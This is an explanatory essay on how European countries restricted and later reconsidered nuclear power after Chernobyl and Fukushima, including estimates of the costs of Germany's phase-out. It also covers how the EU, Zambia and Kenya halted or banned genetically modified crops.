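Sweden did not keep its promise to close all its reactors by 2010. The two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, closed in 1999 and 2005, but ten others were still running in 2010. In February 2009 the governing parties agreed to let companies replace old reactors with new ones, and parliament approved the change by two votes in 2010. The owners later shut four of the ten, mainly because those reactors were losing money, and the remaining six supply about 30 per cent of Sweden's electricity.

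### Italy votes after each disaster

After fallout from Chernobyl reached Italy, the government temporarily restricted leafy vegetables, and milk for young children. Environmental groups and the small Radical Party campaigned for a referendum on nuclear power, which took place in November 1987 with a turnout of 65 per cent.

Italians voted on three nuclear questions: whether to abolish a national committee's power to choose sites for nuclear plants when regional governments failed to, the payments to towns that hosted nuclear or coal plants, and the right of the state electricity company, ENEL, to join nuclear projects abroad. Large majorities said yes to all three. None of the questions was about closing Italy's reactors, but politicians treated the result as a verdict on nuclear power in general, and the last plants had closed by 1990.

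The questions were so indirect because Italian citizens can use this kind of referendum only to repeal all or part of an existing law. Voters could remove the legal support for new plants, but they could not use the referendum to create targeted rules, such as requirements for stricter inspections or better containment buildings.

In 2008 Silvio Berlusconi's government called Italy's phase-out a "terrible mistake" and proposed as many as ten new reactors. Opponents had already collected signatures for another referendum when the Fukushima accident happened, so the accident didn't cause the vote, but it came only three months before it. The government suspended its plans and rewrote the law to try to avoid the vote, but the courts let it go ahead. About 94 per cent of voters chose to repeal the provisions that allowed new reactors.

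The result of Italy's 2011 nuclear referendum was binding only if more than half the electorate voted. Supporters of a law can often defeat such a referendum by staying at home, and the nuclear question might have failed on its own. But Italians were also voting on water privatization and a law that helped Berlusconi avoid court hearings, which gave them other reasons to turn out.

### Germany decides three times

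Local farmers and winegrowers led some of Germany's first big protests against nuclear power, at Wyhl in the 1970s, and the Green party grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement. Klaus Traube, a prominent industry insider, joined the movement after it had begun, as the General Electric engineers did in California. He had run the company that was developing Germany's fast breeder reactor, but became a critic after the domestic intelligence service wrongly suspected him of terrorist contacts and bugged his home.

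Germany's Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but they were in opposition until they formed a government with the Greens in 1998. In June 2000 the government and the power companies agreed to limit how much more electricity each reactor could produce, based on an operating life of about 32 years, and to close it once it reached that limit. A 2002 law enacted this first phase-out and banned new plants. The law came sixteen years after Chernobyl, so the change of government explains its timing better than the accident does.

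According to *Energy, Entropy, Constraints, and Creativity in Economic Growth and Crises*, Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition promised in the 2009 election campaign to let reactors run for longer. In 2010 it extended their lives by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima accident happened a few months later, and Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut for three months while the government reviewed its policy. Less than two weeks later, the Greens did well enough in Baden-Württemberg's state election to take over the leadership of a state that Merkel's party had governed for 58 years.

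The government asked two groups for advice. Its technical advisers on reactor safety reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power loss. An ethics commission that included academics, politicians and church leaders recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade. Merkel told parliament that the accident had changed her view of nuclear risk because it had happened in a country as technologically advanced as Japan. Kasperson and colleagues describe this kind of reaction to an accident.

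Germany's parliament passed a new nuclear phase-out on June 30, 2011. *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) reports that the plan closed eight reactors immediately and required the other nine to close by the end of 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies, the government let the last three run until April 15, 2023.

Germany's phase-out law was much broader than the specific fault at Fukushima. A flooded generator is a reason to move generators, build higher walls and inspect backup power, but a German company that did all of this would still have had to close its reactors. But German campaigners had also been warning about waste and about accidents of any kind since the 1970s. Compared with those warnings, the law was much less overbroad, although it still gave companies no way to keep a plant open by showing that it was safe.

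### France, Finland and Britain had the same accidents in view

France decided in 1974, after the oil crisis, to build reactors quickly, and never held a national referendum on the programme. The state-owned company EDF built them to a few standard designs, and by 1986 they supplied about 70 per cent of the country's electricity. French officials also played down the fallout from Chernobyl, so the public saw fewer signs of danger than Italians did, though this later damaged the officials' reputation.

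French Greens have had enough influence in government to win the closure of particular nuclear plants, but the rest of the industry has survived. A coalition that included them closed Superphénix, an expensive fast breeder reactor, in the late 1990s. François Hollande later promised to close the two old reactors at Fessenheim and to reduce nuclear power's share of electricity. Fessenheim closed in 2020, but parliament dropped the reduction target in 2023.

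Finland decides on each plant separately. The government must find that a proposed reactor is for the overall good of society, parliament must confirm this, and the host municipality can veto it. After Chernobyl, companies shelved plans for a fifth reactor, and parliament rejected a proposal for one in 1993. The rejection did not ban new reactors, so a company could apply again, and parliament approved the fifth reactor in 2002. The Greens left the government in protest, but the other governing parties still had a majority. The reactor, Olkiluoto 3, began regular production on April 16, 2023, the day after Germany closed its last three reactors.

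Fallout from Chernobyl also reached Britain and led to restrictions on the sale of some sheep that lasted until 2012. Even so, the government approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, in 1987. After Fukushima, ministers asked the chief nuclear inspector to look for lessons, and he found no reason to curtail the operation of British plants. The Liberal Democrats, then in government with the Conservatives, had long opposed new nuclear plants, so the coalition agreement let them speak against new plants and abstain in the vote.

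These contrasts make it hard to credit or blame Green parties alone. No Green party was in government when Austria, Sweden and Italy decided against nuclear power, and the German Greens were in opposition in 2011. In Finland and France, Greens joined governments without getting a general phase-out. Greens seem to have mattered most when a larger party already agreed with them, as in Germany in 2000, or feared losing voters to them, as in 2011.

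Referendums don't always produce the broadest option. In September 1990, four years after Chernobyl, Swiss voters rejected a phase-out of nuclear power but accepted a ten-year moratorium on new plants, which ended on schedule.

State ownership alone is a weak explanation for which countries gave up nuclear power. It helped France build quickly, but Austria's Zwentendorf plant and Italy's reactors also belonged to publicly owned companies. The share of electricity that came from nuclear power fits the pattern better. Austria got none from it when it voted in 1978, and Italy got less than 5 per cent just before its plants closed. Sweden got about a quarter in 1980 and kept postponing its exit. France would have had to replace most of its supply. Germany is an exception, since reactors produced more than a fifth of its electricity in 2010 and it still closed them. It also had to pay their owners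 about €2.4 billion in compensation under a 2021 settlement.

### What Germany's phase-out cost

The best-known estimate of the costs comes from the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. They wanted to know how Germany's power plants would have operated if the reactors had stayed open, which nobody can observe directly. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, explains how they estimated it:

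1. They collected data on electricity production, prices and emissions from 2010 to 2019.
2. They trained a machine learning model to predict how much each power plant would produce in a given hour, based on conditions such as demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable energy and the limits of the grid.
3. They used the model to predict production with the phase-out and without it.
4. They treated the difference between the two as the effect of the phase-out, and put a value on the resulting pollution and other costs.

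According to the model, coal plants and net electricity imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. Burning more coal increased harmful air pollution. Deschenes estimates the health costs to Germans at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from a higher risk of death.

News reports often give larger figures from an earlier draft. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reported the draft's estimates as 1,100 additional deaths a year and a total annual cost of $12.2 billion, including $8.7 billion from air pollution. If all of the $8.7 billion represents deaths, that is about $7.9 million per death. A lower value per death would give a lower total for the same number of deaths.

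WePlanet, a campaign group, gives a much higher death toll in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026). It estimates that the additional coal burning would have led to 24,000 premature deaths by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year since 2011, and puts the additional carbon dioxide at 950 million tonnes. The economists' estimate is more useful for the period it covers, because they modelled how individual plants responded to the closures hour by hour.

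### Objections to the estimate

Some researchers question how long the damage lasted. Loiacono and colleagues used synthetic control, a method that compares a country with a weighted mix of others. Their mix consisted of European countries that had nuclear power and no phase-out, weighted to resemble Germany before its policy changed. After the change, Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose above those of the mix for about six years. The gap began to shrink in 2017 and had disappeared by 2023, mainly because renewables were growing and coal use was falling.

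This result doesn't show that closing the reactors had become harmless, because Germany might have had lower emissions than the comparison country if it had built the same wind and solar farms and kept its reactors. The method also assumes that Germany's decision did not affect the countries used to build the comparison. But Germany trades electricity with its neighbours, and if they burned more fuel to supply it, the comparison country's emissions would be too high and the estimated effect of the phase-out too small.

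The results also depend on which emissions are counted. A study by Renuart and Li, which Loiacono and colleagues discuss, also used synthetic control but counted other pollutants as well as all carbon dioxide emissions, including those from cement production. It found an effect that lasted through 2019, the end of its data. Both studies found more pollution in the first several years, so they don't undermine the claim that the 2011 closures caused substantial harm during that time.

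Another objection is that the estimate measures the harm from air pollution more precisely than the benefits of closing reactors. Deschenes accepts that the lower risk of accidents and the savings on waste are hard to measure. But World Nuclear News reported that even the largest estimates of those benefits in the 2019 draft were far below $12 billion a year.

A rough calculation shows how likely a disaster would have to be to justify the phase-out on expected cost alone. If a disastrous accident would cost €500 billion and the phase-out costs €5 billion a year, near the middle of the published range, the reactors would need to have more than a 1 in 100 chance of such an accident each year. That is about 1 in 800 for each of the eight reactors that closed immediately. The draft of WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt of any kind at 1 in 17,000 per reactor each year. That estimate may have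 been too optimistic, and people may reasonably pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, but the gap is large. The calculation leaves out the costs of storing waste.

### The case for the phase-out

Supporters argue that the fight against nuclear power helped to create the industry that is now replacing fossil fuels. Rechsteiner, an economist who spent thirty years in Swiss parliaments, writes in *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* (2020) that opponents of nuclear power became "many thousands of small pioneers of wind and solar technologies". In 2000 the same German government that negotiated the first phase-out guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price for 20 years. Ordinary citizens invested, production grew and costs fell. Germany's annual renewable electricity output rose from 20 terawatt-hours in 1990 to 243 in 2019.

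If cheaper German solar panels helped other countries burn less coal, a study of deaths in Germany would miss a large benefit. But that benefit would be mostly due to the guaranteed prices, which were already in place when Merkel closed the first reactors in 2011. Germany could have kept paying those prices and closed its coal plants before its reactors. Rechsteiner's argument is therefore a better defence of the anti-nuclear movement than of the 2011 closures.

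Rechsteiner also responds to the claim that the phase-out would cause blackouts. The average German customer lost power for 18.67 minutes in 2006 and 10.45 minutes in 2015, although by then the country had shut eight reactors and was using much more wind and solar power. Gawel and Strunz, in *Why Germany’s decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics*, argue that replacing both nuclear power and fossil fuels with renewables is feasible and makes economic sense in the long run. That may be true, but it doesn't settle which plants should close first. Loiacono and colleagues conclude that more careful planning could have reduced the temporary harm.

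The other defence of the phase-out is that the public wanted it. Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out, and suggests that people remember the fear after Chernobyl but cannot trace a death from air pollution to a particular coal plant. In April 2026 Peter Altmaier, a former minister under Merkel, defended the decision on television as a necessary response to public feeling after Fukushima and denied that it had done structural damage to the economy. Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026) disputes that denial. Altmaier based his defence on public feeling rather than on anything engineers had learned about German reactors.

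### Countries reconsider

Several countries have since repealed or loosened their restrictions, though they have gone different distances.

| Country | Earlier decision | Recent change | What the change does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A 2003 law that closed reactors after 40 years and banned new ones | Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025 | Allows new reactors and longer lives for old ones |
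| Denmark | Parliament excluded nuclear power from energy planning in 1985 | The government announced a study of new reactor types in May 2025 | Does not itself lift the restriction |
| Italy | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 | Parliament passed a new framework law in September 2026 | Tells the government to write rules, but approves no reactors |
| Sweden | The 1980 referendum and the 2010 end date | The government changed its energy target in 2023, and parliament later eased limits on new reactors and approved state financing | Allows and subsidizes new reactors |
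| Switzerland | A 2017 vote that banned new plants | Parliament voted to lift the ban in June 2026 | Has no effect unless voters agree in February 2027 |

Belgium's phase-out began under a coalition that included two Green parties, which had done the most to bring it about. In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, another coalition that included the Greens agreed to keep two reactors open for ten more years. Parliament repealed the phase-out law in 2025 by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions.

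Italy's Senate gave the new nuclear law final approval on September 23, 2026, by 81 votes to 51. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law sets general principles and gives the government 12 months to write detailed rules on building plants, running them and managing their waste. After the vote, the law still needed the president's signature and official publication. If the government completes the detailed rules, Italy will replace a broad ban with targeted regulation, an option its voters never had in a referendum.

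Switzerland's ban on new nuclear power plants remains in force, although parliament voted on June 18 to lift it, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026). Swiss citizens can force a referendum on a new law by collecting enough signatures, and an alliance of left-wing and centrist parties submitted more than 131,800, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). The vote is set for February 28, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*. Voters approved the ban in an earlier referendum and could now use this one to keep it.

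Governments have mostly changed their minds about what they lose by going without nuclear power. The Swiss energy minister, Albert Rosti, argued for keeping the option open to secure the country's long-term electricity supply (Euronews, *Switzerland heading towards referendum on new nuclear power plants*, 2026). Giorgia Meloni's government in Italy gives similar reasons, including rising demand, climate targets and the energy shortages that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine (ABC News, *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). In the expected-loss calculation, these reasons raise *B*, the benefit a country gives up by imposing a ban, even if people fear an accident as much as before.

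Fear of nuclear power may also be fading. ABC News cites a June 2026 survey in which about 55 per cent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant. Support was highest among younger people, who don't remember Chernobyl. Supporters say that small modular reactors, which companies would build partly in factories, could be safer than older reactors, although no company has yet shown that they work commercially at scale in Europe.

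Lifting a ban does not bring the nuclear industry back. Italy still has no permanent storage site for the waste from reactors that closed more than thirty years ago, and a single small reactor could cost between €3 billion and €6 billion. Michele Governatori, an adviser at the Italian climate think tank ECCO, told ABC News that clear rules would be welcome, but expected them to show that few private investors want to build reactors.

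## Genetically modified crops in Europe: industry reassurance and distrusted regulators

Genetically modified (GM) crops had caused no disaster comparable to Chernobyl, which opponents of nuclear power could cite. Most early GM crops carried an added gene that let them survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide, and nobody has shown that eating them made anyone ill. By the end of 1998 the European Union had approved 18 GM plants, according to a chronology from Enviweb, a Czech environmental news site. The EU then approved no others until May 2004.

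### Mad cow disease and the first soybeans

British officials had known about mad cow disease since 1986. It destroys the brains of cattle, and it spread because farmers fed cattle the remains of other animals. For ten years ministers told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On March 20, 1996, the health secretary told Parliament that ten unusually young patients had developed a new form of a fatal brain disease, most likely from infected cattle. The human disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

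A public inquiry into BSE (mad cow disease), led by Lord Phillips, concluded in 2000 that the British government had not lied. Officials had believed the risk to people was remote and had played it down because they feared an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance a mistake, because people felt betrayed when the truth came out.

Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, and AI Impacts rates its relevance to GM crops as low. But AI Impacts links both the disease and Dolly the sheep, the clone that Scottish scientists presented in 1997, to a double-digit rise in opposition to GM crops in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. The timing fits both events, so it can't show how much either contributed. But mad cow disease gave people a specific reason to doubt official advice about food shortly before officials gave them more of it.

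On April 3, 1996, two weeks after the announcement in Parliament, the EU approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had genetically modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup. Only about 2 per cent of that year's American soybeans were GM, but exporters mixed them with the rest and called separation impractical. Greenpeace activists tried to block the ships when they arrived in the autumn. Manufacturers used soy in many foods, from bread to chocolate, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid the GM beans. EU rules requiring labels on food made from this soybean took effect only in September 1998.

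A labelled product did much better at first. In February 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes, which was labelled as genetically modified and cost less than ordinary purée. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans in three years. This fits Kolodinsky and Lusk's explanation for their Vermont results, that people worry less about a risk they can choose to avoid. The low price must have helped too, and the label didn't protect the purée when newspapers turned against GM food in 1999.

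### Monsanto's advertisements and Pusztai's potatoes

Monsanto tried to win Europeans over with advertising. Its British newspaper campaign, which began in June 1998 and cost about £1 million, acknowledged that people disagreed about GM food and told readers how to contact critics such as Greenpeace. The Advertising Standards Authority later upheld several complaints that the advertisements were misleading. In a report from autumn 1998 that Greenpeace obtained, Monsanto's own pollster found that British support for GM food was still collapsing. The advertisements clearly failed to stop this collapse, but they may not have caused it, since Prince Charles attacked GM food in the same month that they first appeared and press coverage was becoming more hostile.

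In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems, and that it was unfair to use the public as guinea pigs. The institute first promoted the findings, then suspended him within days and did not renew his contract. This looked like a cover-up to many people, especially after about 20 scientists publicly backed him in February 1999.

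The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that deters insects. To separate the effect of the protein from that of the genetic modification, Pusztai fed GM potatoes to some rats, ordinary potatoes to others, and ordinary potatoes mixed with the lectin to a third group. He reported that some changes in the gut appeared only in rats that ate the GM potatoes, and suspected that the modification itself caused them. If he was right, every GM crop might have the same problem, so a result about one experimental potato, which nobody was selling, became a warning about the whole technology.

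The evidence was too weak to support Árpád Pusztai's claim that genetically modified potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed his work in June 1999 and found flaws in its design, execution and analysis. *The Lancet* drew further criticism that October when it published part of the work, which used only six rats in each group. The government had already tried to reassure the public in February, when Tony Blair let it be known that he was happy to eat GM food. The *Daily Mirror* responded by calling him "the Prime Monster".

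Supermarkets reacted before ministers did. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, announced in early 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own brands. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's followed in March 1999, and Tesco, Unilever and Nestlé in April. Fear of losing customers to a rival was reason enough to withdraw the ingredients, even for a company that did not believe GM soy was dangerous, and GM soy offered shoppers little benefit that might have kept them from switching. The withdrawals also made it easier for governments to halt approvals, because an approval was worth less to a seed company once major food companies refused to buy the crop.

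### How ministers stopped approvals without a ban

EU law regulated crops according to the technique used to make them, so every GM plant had to go through the same procedure. A company applied to one member state. If that state approved and another objected, the decision moved to the European level:

1. The Commission proposed a decision to a committee of national officials, who could accept it with 62 of their 87 weighted votes.
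2. If they did not accept it, the proposal went to national ministers in the Council, who needed the same majority.
3. If the ministers failed to decide within three months, the Commission had to adopt the proposal itself.

The Commission had used the last step in January 1997 to approve an insect-resistant maize that most governments opposed. Austria and Luxembourg soon banned it, and more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against GM food. After that, the Commission was much less willing to overrule governments.

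Two more scares came just before the environment ministers met in June 1999. In May, researchers at Cornell University reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize killed monarch butterfly caterpillars in the laboratory, although later field studies found little danger. In Belgium, shops pulled chicken and eggs from their shelves because animal feed contained dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Officials had known about it for weeks before they told the public, and the government lost an election over it.

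BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) reported that ministers rejected a French and Greek call for a formal moratorium after more than 20 hours of talks. The EU had no power to impose a ban anyway, according to the trade newspaper BioWorld, so governments put two declarations in the meeting's minutes instead. A Danish parliamentary paper, eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), reproduces both.

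| | First declaration | Second declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg | Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden |
| What they intended | To have new authorizations suspended | To approve nothing until someone demonstrated that it had no adverse effect on health or the environment |
| How it would end | When the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing GM products | No general end date, but each product could in theory qualify |

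The second declaration set a standard of proof that no company could meet if officials took it literally. This standard resembles the strong version of the precautionary principle. The signatories of the first declaration asked for something the EU could deliver, though people usually treat that declaration as the tougher one because it openly called for a suspension.

The five governments that signed the first declaration held 30 of the 87 votes. Approval required 62, so they could block it in both the committee and the Council. The Commission could still have adopted a proposal afterwards, but it chose not to. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later found that the five states, the Commission or both had prevented approvals, according to the environmental treaty database InforMEA.

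The politics of the halt resembled those of some nuclear phase-outs. The French and Italian environment ministers, Dominique Voynet and Edo Ronchi, were both Greens in coalitions led by larger parties. Their governments were not consistently opposed to the technology. The EU's environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, pointed out that the Commission was still reviewing applications submitted through some of the same countries. CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported in *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* that she had written to ask them about the contradiction.

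Governments also added conditions for ending the halt. In 1999 the five governments asked for labelling and traceability. When ministers met in Paris the following year, they also wanted rules on environmental liability, as BioWorld reported. The EU agreed a new approval law in December 2000, but Margot Wallström, by then the environment commissioner, said that governments would not discuss lifting the halt until they had seen the remaining proposals (GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*).

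The halt fails the first three tests of overbreadth. It covered every new GM plant, including those unrelated to potatoes or butterflies. It treated low-risk and high-risk plants alike, and companies could not win approval by providing better evidence. It does better on the fourth test because governments had said which laws would end it, and the EU eventually passed most of them.

### What the developers said

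The companies mostly said that their crops were safe and that labels would mislead people by implying otherwise. One exception was Zeneca, the British company behind the tomato purée, which supported labelling it. Monsanto also relied heavily on regulators. Its communications director, Phil Angell, told the writer Michael Pollan in 1998 that the company wanted to sell as much GM food as possible, and that "assuring its safety is the F.D.A.'s job".

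European companies received similar advice in 1997. In a document that Greenpeace obtained, the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller told their trade association to stay out of arguments about health and environmental risks because the companies would lose. It recommended leaving politicians and regulators to assure the public that the products were safe. But the mad cow announcement a year earlier had given Europeans strong reason to doubt officials' assurances.

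Warnings came from Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Prince Charles and a few scientists. Pusztai comes closest to a dissenting insider, since he worked on a publicly funded study of potatoes that might eventually have been sold. But he tested the potatoes rather than developing them, and European opposition had been growing for two years before he appeared on television. Most of the biologists who had called for the 1974 pause had long since stopped worrying.

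The European halt is therefore strong evidence that broad restrictions don't require a warning from the developer. Governments stopped approving a technology whose makers had spent years calling it safe. But the halt doesn't show that reassurance causes bans, since Americans kept eating Monsanto's soybeans after the company gave them much the same assurances.

### Why the United States did not stop

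By 1999, American farmers were growing GM varieties in more than half of their soybean fields. In a conference paper that Just Food summarized, Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel attributed the difference between the United States and Europe to timing, the structure of government, the relative strength of industry and campaigners, and greater European resistance to new farm technology.

American regulation gave opponents fewer bodies or votes that could block a decision. No committee of state governments had to vote on each crop, so a Green minister in one state could not have held up approval for the whole country. In 1986 the White House divided responsibility for GM products among existing agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1992 the FDA decided to treat most food from GM crops like other food, without special labels. *Regulating GMOs in the United States and Europe*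 (Shishido, 2014) calls the American approach "forced invisibility".

The usual explanation also mentions that the United States had no food scandal like mad cow disease, but it did have one about GM food. In September 2000, campaigners found traces of StarLink maize in taco shells. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved this maize only for animal feed because it could not rule out that an insecticidal protein in it caused allergies. Companies recalled about 300 products. Government tests on people who reported reactions found no evidence that the protein was to blame. The response was narrow: the maker withdrew StarLink, and the agency stopped approving crops for animal feed alone. Americans had not recently learned that officials were wrong about a deadly disease in their food, and farmers were already growing GM crops on millions of hectares.

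Economists put more weight on who stood to gain. Zilberman, Graff and Hochman argue in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (2015) that regulation reflects the conflicting interests of different groups and their relative political power. American seed companies and large grain farms had a lot to gain. Europe's big chemical companies earned much of their income from pesticides, and the agricultural economist Wesseler notes that insect-resistant crops reduce pesticide sales while benefiting whoever owns the new seeds. European farmers grew little soy, and most did not have the insect problems the new maize was meant to solve.

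The interests of farmers and chemical companies explain why so few powerful Europeans fought for GM crops, but not why approvals stopped when they did. Those interests were much the same in 1999 as in 1996, when the EU was still approving crops. Several European chemical companies also had GM crops of their own waiting for approval. Between those years, public opinion shifted, food scares occurred and governments changed, and these events explain the timing better. Weak support from industry and farmers probably prolonged the halt, because ministers faced little pressure to end it.

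### The new laws and the trade dispute

The EU met most of its governments' conditions with new laws. A 2001 directive required companies to assess indirect and long-term effects, monitor their crops after approval and reapply after ten years. Two regulations in 2003 gave the scientific assessment to the new European Food Safety Authority and required companies to trace GM ingredients through the supply chain. They also required labels on foods such as soybean oil even if no modified DNA remained in them, but not on meat and milk from animals that ate GM feed.

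In May 2004, after ministers had again failed to agree, the Commission used a power it had left unused since 1998 and approved an insect-resistant sweet maize called Bt-11 for import. This ended the halt on approvals by what Beran (2005), in *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs*, calls "legal default". Ministers still resisted, and a year later 22 of the 25 member states voted to keep eight national bans on particular GM crops.

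The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the WTO, whose rules require governments to decide on applications without undue delay. The EU argued that no moratorium existed. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003 (University of Reading, *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006*). The actual gap in approvals was longer, because the panel considered only the period from the ministers' declarations to its own establishment.

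IISD, a sustainable development institute, reported from the provisional ruling that the panel also found undue delay for 24 products and too little scientific evidence behind the national bans. The panel made no recommendation about the general halt because approvals had resumed. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe, so it is a mistake to cite the ruling as a scientific verdict. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the halt as a political decision to wait for a more rigorous system, which is close to what the ministers had said.

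### National opt-outs and what Europe grows now

The end of the halt did little for farmers who wanted to grow GM crops. ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013) reports that Monsanto stopped seeking approval to grow new crops in the EU. In 2015 a directive let each country restrict or ban cultivation of a crop even after the EU had approved it. The ministers' draft allowed this for reasons "other than health or environment considerations", such as social and economic ones (Council of the EU, *Environment Council, 12 June 2014*, 2014).

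As with California and nuclear reactors, the higher level of government kept control of safety, but the lower level could refuse the technology for other reasons. A European government that distrusted the EU's assessment of a maize variety could not set its own safety standard, but it could ban farmers from growing the maize.

Nineteen of the 28 member states used the opt-out, according to the *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026) by Anses, the French food safety agency. Some applied it to only part of their territory. The EU still allows only one GM crop to be grown, an insect-resistant maize from 1998 called MON810. The table shows its area in the EU. The figures for the last two years come from Anses, and the earlier ones come from *Europe*, published by Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops.

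| Year | Area in hectares | Countries growing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 136,338 | Spain, Portugal, Slovakia, Czech Republic |
| 2021 | 100,927 | Spain, Portugal |
| 2022 | 69,910 | Spain, Portugal |
| 2023 | 48,225 | Spain, Portugal |
| 2024 | 70,317 | Spain, Portugal |

Politics explains only part of the decline in GM crops in Europe. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a US government report, attributes part of the decline in Spain to a shortage of water for maize of any kind. It also calls MON810, the GM maize grown there, obsolete. Spanish farmers use MON810 mainly in the Ebro valley, where the corn borer, a caterpillar, is a constant problem, and they expected to plant almost 70,000 hectares in 2025. American farmers grow GM crops on more than 70 million hectares, about a thousand times as much.

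Europe still imports large amounts of GM soy and maize for animal feed. The feed saves European farmers money, and shoppers see no label for it. Spain's livestock industry depends on such imports, and the EU continues to approve new varieties for import, including a maize called DP51291 in September 2025. Manufacturers have mostly removed GM ingredients from food that would need a GM label, so few shoppers see one. The lasting restrictions therefore apply mainly to growing GM crops and to food sold directly to people.

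### Zambia refuses food aid

During a severe drought in 2002, the United States offered southern African countries maize that included GM varieties. Several accepted it only in milled form, so that farmers could not plant it. Zambia refused even milled maize, although more than two million Zambians needed food. President Levy Mwanawasa said that hunger was no reason to give people poison. A delegation of Zambian scientists toured South Africa, Europe and the United States and then supported the refusal. They were concerned about the effect on people who ate maize at almost every meal and on local varieties, and about losing export sales in Europe.

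The United States told the WTO panel that the EU's halt had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict GM products, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The worry about exports partly supports this claim, but milling the grain would have protected local crops and exports at least as well as refusing it did. The remaining objection was about health, and Zambia's leaders could cite Europe's caution as evidence that the question was still open. The World Food Programme found other food for the country, so there is no reliable count of deaths due to the refusal.

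### Kenya's ban and the Séralini study

In September 2012 a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini reported that rats developed more tumours and died earlier after eating a GM maize or drinking water containing Roundup. Photographs of rats with huge tumours appeared around the world. The team had let journalists see the paper early only if they promised not to consult other scientists before it came out.

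The team had divided 200 rats into groups of ten. For each sex, nine groups received GM maize, Roundup or both at various doses, and only one group received neither. The rats were of a strain that often develops tumours in old age, and the team kept them for two years. With such small groups, chance alone can produce alarming differences. If every rat had a 50 per cent chance of a tumour whatever it ate, the chance that seven or more rats in a particular group of ten would develop one is about 17 per cent. The chance of this happening in at least one of nine treated groups is 1 − 0.83^9, or roughly 80 per cent.

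The European Food Safety Authority rejected the conclusions of Séralini's study within weeks. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013, saying that it had found no fraud but that the results were inconclusive. Another journal republished it in 2014. Larger, publicly funded feeding studies later did not find the harm Séralini had reported.

By then Kenya's cabinet had banned imports of GM food and the open cultivation of GM crops. It acted on November 8, 2012, seven weeks after the study appeared, and the health minister, Beth Mugo, cited the study. The cabinet imposed a blanket ban even though Kenya already had a targeted system, with a 2009 biosafety law, an agency to assess each product, and four sets of regulations. The Court of Appeal recounts in Kenya Law's *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025) that the ban was to last until experts had reviewed the effects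 on human health. A task force completed a review in 2014, but the government never published it, and the ban stayed for another eight years despite the journal's retraction of the study.

In October 2022, during another drought, a new cabinet lifted the ban. Opponents went to court, and judges have reached different conclusions:

- *December 2022.* The High Court froze the decision while it waited for expert evidence, citing the precautionary principle.
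- *October 2023.* The environment court dismissed a separate challenge. Its judge said it could not be true that all of Kenya's regulators had "conspired" to expose the public to disaster (Seed World's *Kenya's Environment Court Dismisses Case Challenging Importation and Cultivation of GM Crops*).
- *November 2024.* The High Court threw out the remaining petitions because the environment court had already settled the matter.
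- *March 2025.* The Court of Appeal barred the government from allowing GM imports or taking further steps to lift the ban until it had heard an appeal.

The Court of Appeal relied on the argument that GM crops are almost impossible to withdraw once they have spread. That is a reasonable argument for delaying cultivation, but the order also covers imported food, and the argument is much weaker for milled maize, which cannot grow. The judges expected the delay to last "a couple of months". In June 2026, Leny still described legal disputes over biotechnology as part of the crisis in Kenya's maize sector (*Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs*, 2026). Cotton is the only GM crop that Kenyan farmers may grow commercially (The Star, *No GMO will enter Kenya without approval, Government assures*, 2026).

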